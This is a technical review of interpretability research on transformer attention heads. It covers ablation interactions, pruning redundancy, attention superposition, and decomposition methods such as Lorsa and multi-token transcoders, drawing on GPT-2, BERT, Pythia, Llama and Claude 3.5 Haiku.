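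| Pair | Drop without the first | Drop without the second | Drop without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and the backup head | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.6 | +0.8 |
| A and the suppressing head | 1.3 | −1.5 | 0.7 | +0.9 |
| Two heads in a chain | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 |

We can tell the backup head from the suppressing head by ablating each one alone, because removing the suppressing head raises the logit. The sign of the interaction doesn't help, because it is positive for both heads.

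### Removing pairs and groups of heads

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million groups of three, so researchers have to choose which to test. Wang and colleagues removed the same sets of heads from the full model and from their 26-head circuit. If the circuit is complete, removing a set should give similar results in both. It did for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for exceptions, they found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained why they matter.

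In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from the circuit. For each pair, they looked for the strongest interaction of either sign across the 256 possible settings of the other eight heads. They call the interaction synergy when two heads together help more than the sum of their separate contributions, and redundancy when they help less.

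| Pair | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-Inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate-token and S-Inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two Name Movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-Inhibition Heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Most of this fits the known circuit. Induction heads send their signal through the S-Inhibition Heads, so each needs the other. Duplicate-token and induction heads both signal that a name is repeated, so one can replace the other. However, the paper's figures show more synergy than redundancy between pairs of Name Movers and between pairs of S-Inhibition Heads, although it describes pairs of the same type as mainly redundant. The scores also come from the most extreme settings, some of which remove most of the ten heads.

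Aghilar and colleagues report that heads 9.9 and 10.0 have almost no effect when tested singly. Their single-head score measures what one head adds when the other nine are missing. A Name Mover adds little in that case because it receives no signal about which name to avoid. Wang and colleagues instead removed each head's direct effect from the intact model and found that both heads matter a great deal. The ten heads in Aghilar and colleagues' experiment include no negative or backup heads, so it does not directly measure how those heads compensate.

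Other researchers use "redundancy" for cases where removing two heads together does less damage than the sum of removing each alone. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested all 15 pairs of six heads in a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Removing one pair together lowered the score by 0.732, while the drops from removing each head alone added up to 2.244, and the paper calls this redundancy. Removing a head and its backup together would instead do more damage than the sum of the separate removals.

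Removing at least one of the heads in that pair alone must do harm of 1.122 or more, which is more than removing both does. A simple chain can't explain this. The experiment used zero ablation, which may have put the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

Two other papers measure interactions between attention heads and MLPs. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) finds nonzero interactions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) finds a clear interaction in one of several medical language models, where the joint effect was 24% smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The interactions in the other models were too small to interpret without repeating the experiment.

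The effects of removing larger groups of heads are also hard to interpret. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) divides a model's heads into communities and compares the effects of removing five induction heads, the rest of their community, and the whole community. In four models, the first two effects added up to well over the effect of removing the whole community. This could happen because the induction heads and the rest of the community need each other, or because the model can't lose much more than all of its ability to use repeated text. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, and removing a comparison group, half of it drawn from the same community, destroyed 90.5% of that ability. With groups this large, it is hard to tell whether the damage comes from losing particular heads or from losing so many at once.

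## Attention patterns spread over several heads

Several heads may do the same job, so that none of them matters much alone. A layer may also divide a job among its heads so that you can't interpret any one head without adding the outputs of the others. Neither case fits names such as "induction head" and "Name Mover", which imply that one head does one recognisable job.

### How many heads a model can lose

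Early evidence came from pruning. Michel and colleagues removed the 96 encoder heads of their English-to-French translation model one at a time. The BLEU score, 36.05 with all heads in place, never fell by more than 0.53, and most removals raised it slightly.

The effects of the encoder's heads are not independent. Keeping only a fifth of the heads lowered the score to around 30. The 96 changes add up to a gain of about 2.6 points, and although much of that is probably noise, removing most of the heads should have done little harm if their effects were independent.

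In a second test, which included BERT, Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in one layer at a time and left the other layers intact. BERT's accuracy on MNLI never fell by as much as one percentage point. One head was also enough for most layers of the translation model, but keeping only one in the last layer where the decoder attends to the encoder's output lowered the model's score by 13.56 BLEU points.

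To prune the whole model at once, they ranked heads by how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to each head's output:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here $\xi_h$ multiplies head $h$'s output and equals 1 in the normal model. Removing heads in this order caused no noticeable loss up to 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's, but performance dropped sharply after that. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone gave worse results.

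Removing heads one at a time can also mislead a human observer. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023), an expert at first thought only three heads mattered for a certain image, based on a tool that pruned one head at a time and ignored the dependency between heads.

Redundancy also appears in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave it a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". They suppressed the signal that marks "Sally" as an aunt's name, but only where attention heads use it to decide where to attend. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to stop it repeating the name. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads. They suspect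 that self-repair by later heads explains the difference.

Some behaviours have fewer backups. *Head pursuit* reports that editing as few as 1% of a model's heads can reliably suppress or strengthen a chosen concept in its output.

### Explaining away

Zheng, Wu and Kong (2021), in *Cascaded Head-colliding Attention*, cite the pruning results and a 2019 study by Voita and colleagues as evidence that many heads attend to the same parts of a text. They attribute this overlap to the standard design, which ignores interactions between heads. Their remedy relies on explaining away, a phenomenon in probability theory in which two independent causes become dependent once we observe an effect they share.

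Suppose each of two heads finds the right token half the time, independently, and the model answers correctly if at least one does. The model is right 75% of the time. Among its correct answers, head 1 found the token in 0.5/0.75, or 67%, of cases. If we also learn that head 2 found the token, the probability that head 1 found it drops back to 50%, because head 2 already accounts for the correct answer.

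This dependence concerns what we can infer about the heads. It differs from mutual inhibition because neither head changes the other while the model runs. A standard layer also lacks the uncertainty that explaining away requires, because the input determines every attention pattern.

Zheng and colleagues therefore make the attention scores random. Ideally, training would favour patterns that are likely given both the input and the correct output. A head that accounts for the output would then discourage other heads from attending to the same tokens. Computing this exactly is too hard, so their model, CODA, links the heads through the layer below. The average scores of head $i$ in layer $l$ are

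$$\mu_i^l = Q_iK_i^\top + \sigma_i(Z^{l-1})$$

where $Z^{l-1}$ holds the scores of all heads in the previous layer and $\sigma_i$ is a small neural network. The layer adds random noise to these averages before the softmax.

CODA lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 0.6 and raised the BLEU score for English-to-German translation by 0.6. These gains are only weak evidence that explaining away helps. The term $\sigma_i(Z^{l-1})$ implements many-to-one sharing from one layer to the next, which could be useful by itself. Zheng and colleagues also excluded the correct output from the distribution that generates the patterns, because it isn't available at test time, so explaining away can act only indirectly, through training.

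### Collaboration, redundancy and interference in vision models

*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers*, from 2026, sorts the heads of image models by how their attention relates to that of other heads and to the task:

| Relation | What the heads attend to |
|---|---|
| Collaboration | different parts of the same object, such as a dog's ears and its eyes |
| Redundancy | much the same regions |
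| Interference | background unrelated to the object |

A fourth category, expertise, covers heads that specialise in something the task needs, such as letters or shapes.

To test redundancy, the study removes the redundant heads and finds that the model's overall attention map changes very little, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads visibly distorts it. To test interference, it uses Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which the background can mislead a classifier. The table shows a vision transformer's accuracy on all images and on the group it classifies least accurately.

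| Heads removed | Worst group | All images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| Random heads | 49.9% | 76.2% |
| Interfering heads | 60.1% | 83.3% |

The figures for randomly chosen heads are averages of five trials, and the gain from removing interfering heads is far outside their spread. This shows that the interfering heads harm performance on this task, but not that they disturb other heads, because a head that writes irrelevant information into a shared sum would also harm performance. *CIGMA* also studies reliance on backgrounds, but scores each head individually. Whether a head interferes also depends on the task, since attention to the background would help a model recognise landscapes.

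*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found harmful heads in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Removing one of the 144 heads in its image encoder raised retrieval performance by up to 1.2%. Removing all the individually harmful heads together raised it further, so their effects at least partly add up.

The evidence that heads collaborate is mainly that their attention maps cover an object better together than apart. This doesn't show that the model needs both groups of heads, and testing that would take joint ablations. Borde (2026), in *Beyond Parallelism*, shows that in theory several heads can jointly speed up the spread of information between tokens if they differ in the right ways.

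### One function in two heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that one function is spread over several heads, while each head carries parts of several functions. A layer could then have more functions than heads. Redundant heads differ in that each can perform a whole function by itself.

For example, a text might mention an apple, a violin and a hammer, and the next word should be "fruit". Two heads each give a third of their attention to each object. If head 1 gave all its attention to one object, it would add 6 to the logit of "fruit" for the apple, add 6 to "music" for the violin, or subtract 6 from "tool" for the hammer. Head 2 would do the same, but with the signs for "music" and "tool" reversed.

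| Logit | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fruit" | +2 | +2 | +4 |
| "music" | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| "tool" | −2 | +2 | 0 |

Neither head attends specifically to "apple". Head 1 promotes "music" as much as "fruit", and head 2 promotes "tool" as much as "fruit". But the sum of their outputs is exactly what one head would write if it attended only to "apple" and added 4 to "fruit". In other texts, head 1 could attend only to a violin and promote "music" by itself, and head 2 could attend only to a hammer and promote "tool" by itself, so the two heads would perform three functions in total.

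Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model that learns to do something similar. It starts with five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern $A_g$ and OV circuit $W_g$, and has to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. The same $2 \times 5$ matrix $M$ combines both the patterns and the OV circuits. If $X$ holds the residual stream with one row per token, the two heads together write

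$$\sum_{h=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_g M_{hg}A_g\Big)X\Big(\sum_{g'}M_{hg'}W_{g'}\Big)=\sum_{g,g'}(M^\top M)_{gg'}\,A_g X W_{g'}$$

before a final step that sets negative numbers to zero. The terms with $g = g'$ are the ones the model needs. The others apply one feature's pattern with another feature's OV circuit, which is interference. They would vanish only if the five columns of $M$ were all at right angles, which is impossible in two dimensions.

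Interference does little harm if most entries of the patterns and OV circuits are zero, because $A_g$ then rarely selects anything that $W_{g'}$ reads. Consistent with this, the model packed all five features into two heads when the OV circuits were sparse, but usually showed no superposition when they were dense. The geometry of the packed features was much like that in earlier toy models of superposition. However, the toy model is given the five patterns and adds them without a softmax, so it doesn't show that real heads could produce such combinations.

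#### Several jobs in one head

A head can also have several unrelated jobs without any superposition. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three:

- In years that the model splits into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", it attends from the second token to the first.
- In long words, it attends from later parts to earlier ones.
- At the end of a line, it attends to the previous line break, which helps the model to work out how long the line is.

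The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. Because a head can write in many directions, its output alone is enough for later components to distinguish the behaviours. A single neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has several meanings, distinguishing them requires other neurons as well. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the head shares any of its three behaviours with other heads.

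### Evidence from language models

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for superposition in an 18-layer language model. They trained a multi-token transcoder with 100,000 features to replace an attention layer. Each feature reads one direction from the tokens it attends to and writes one direction. Its attention pattern is a weighted sum of the original heads' patterns, and the weights can be negative.

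Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They treat this as moderate evidence for superposition.

The flexible version was bound to have some advantage, because using one head is a special case of using several. Ordinary redundancy could also explain part of the advantage. If two heads do the same job with slightly different patterns, the flexible version can represent both with one feature, but the restricted version needs two.

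The same problem affects their evidence that functions are spread across layers. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that describe activations with a few active features, on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. But if both layers carried the same information, separate autoencoders would duplicate each feature, which would also give a factor of about two.

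Kamath and colleagues developed a way to trace why a head attends where it does. They write the residual stream as a sum of features, with directions $u_m$ and strengths $a_m$ at the query and $v_n$ and $b_n$ at the key. Leaving out bias and error terms, the attention score is then

$$s_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, u_m^\top W_{QK}\, v_n$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features contributes to the attention score. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", some heads copy "Sue". In those heads, the feature for "Mary" matches a feature for "token after Mary", and features for aunts' and uncles' names separately match each other. So even one head's attention score can combine several searches.

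The method also measures how much of a signal each head carries, which revealed a group of heads that work together. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" if the two fit. If asked whether a banana is red, it uses "discordance heads", which attend there instead. The concordance heads also respond to correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, and the discordance heads to incorrect ones. Scaling the output of one such head could reverse the model's answer, and scaling several together had a stronger effect. Kamath and colleagues suggest that different concordance heads may check different aspects of a statement.

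Those heads make sense individually, so they are not an example of superposition. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they still had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear in a group. The measurements from the 18-layer model make superposition plausible but don't identify such a case.

### Splitting heads into smaller units

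He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace each attention layer with thousands of smaller units. Their method, Lorsa, gives each unit an attention pattern $A$, one direction $w_V$ to read and one direction $w_O$ to write. At token $i$, a unit has the activation

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j)$$

and writes $z_i w_O$. Only the units with the largest activations write anything at a given token. Training minimises the difference between the units' total output and that of the original layer.

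| Model | Heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Separate QK circuits | Active units per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

Lorsa's units include narrower versions of known heads, such as induction units for surnames or for the word "you". In 24 comparisons on an automated interpretability test, Lorsa's units scored significantly higher than sparse autoencoder features in 6 and significantly lower in 3. The other 15 showed no significant difference.

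He and colleagues also traced the units in Pythia-160M back to the original heads. About half came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (This breakdown is from the appendix; according to the main text, only about 25% were spread over several heads.) However, a unit being spread over several heads doesn't by itself establish superposition. For example, the "you" unit draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, and both are recognisable induction heads.

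In one set of experiments, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. Fixing the QK circuits to those of the original heads raised this only to 12.4%, so most of what the units reproduce doesn't require new attention patterns. This may be consistent with the large penalty for restricting transcoder features to one head, because that penalty was measured in the number of active features at equal error. If adding features reduces the error only slowly, a small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of features.

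### Estimating a number together

The Llama units show how several imprecise detectors can identify an exact number. For "36+62=", six units bring information about the two numbers to the end of the text:

| Number | What its three units detect | Only number that fits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 27 to 43; last digit 4, 5 or 6; last digit 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| Second | 38 to 63; 55 to 99; last digit 2 | 62 |

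No single unit identifies either number. But these are Lorsa's units, so the example doesn't show that the original heads split the computation in the same way.

Original heads share a related task in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An earlier Anthropic study, from 2025, examined how the model tracks line length to break lines at the right place. As Luger and colleagues summarise it, heads in one layer count characters, and a head in the next layer uses their output to compute the line's width.

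Combining heads can make such an estimate more precise. Suppose one head's output rises until a line has 40 characters and then stays constant, while another's starts to rise only at 40. The sum of the two outputs can distinguish all lengths up to 80, which neither can do alone. Luger and colleagues don't count the line-breaking heads as superposition, because each is interpretable by itself.

### Are the smaller units real?

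A method that must use thousands of narrow units to describe a layer will produce narrow units even if the model has none. Anthropic reported this worry about small networks that classify handwritten digits. The features looked interpretable, but the researchers found no clear sign that they were "true features" rather than clusters of similar images. Low error required either about as many features as images or many active features per image.

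Toy models have a similar problem because researchers choose the functions in advance. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* drew the objection that there is no reason to expect the model to use the assumed units if they aren't natural to it. One author largely agreed but still found some of the model's behaviour interesting.

The main concern with Lorsa and the transcoders is that each unit can write in only one direction. Copying a repeated word involves many directions, so these methods split it across many units, such as the induction units for surnames and for "you". Jermyn and colleagues grouped transcoder features by the heads they use and found groups of every size, with no natural boundary between narrow and broad functions.

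Luger and colleagues studied a head that may have only one broad function. It helps Claude 3.5 Haiku answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct answer, and it also finds relevant content in other kinds of text. Different features are active in each case, but the head's key matrix maps many of them to similar directions. A method restricted to narrow units would split this broad function into separate ones.

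Lorsa also doesn't fully separate its units. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 units shares a QK circuit, and the error increased greatly when these circuits were smaller than those of the original heads. A group of units with a shared QK circuit closely resembles an ordinary head, as He and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the units also remained inactive, and the researchers don't understand why.

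Lorsa's units often match features that sparse autoencoders find separately, which counts in its favour. But both methods look for sparse, one-directional features, and their errors are correlated, so they may miss the same things. Interventions provide stronger support because they test whether a unit affects the model's behaviour. He and colleagues used one such method, path patching, to find units involved in particular tasks. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes a different approach and also finds interpretable parts within heads' QK circuits, which suggests that a whole head is sometimes too large a unit.

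Researchers disagree on what the existing evidence shows. For example, He and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, as evidence that several heads contribute to one feature. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites the same study to support the view that single heads hold independent representations.

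As a more direct test, Luger and colleagues propose taking a head with several clear functions, finding weights for separate heads that each perform one of them, and checking whether the combined output of these heads matches the original head's. Their head for years, long words and line breaks would be a natural first case.
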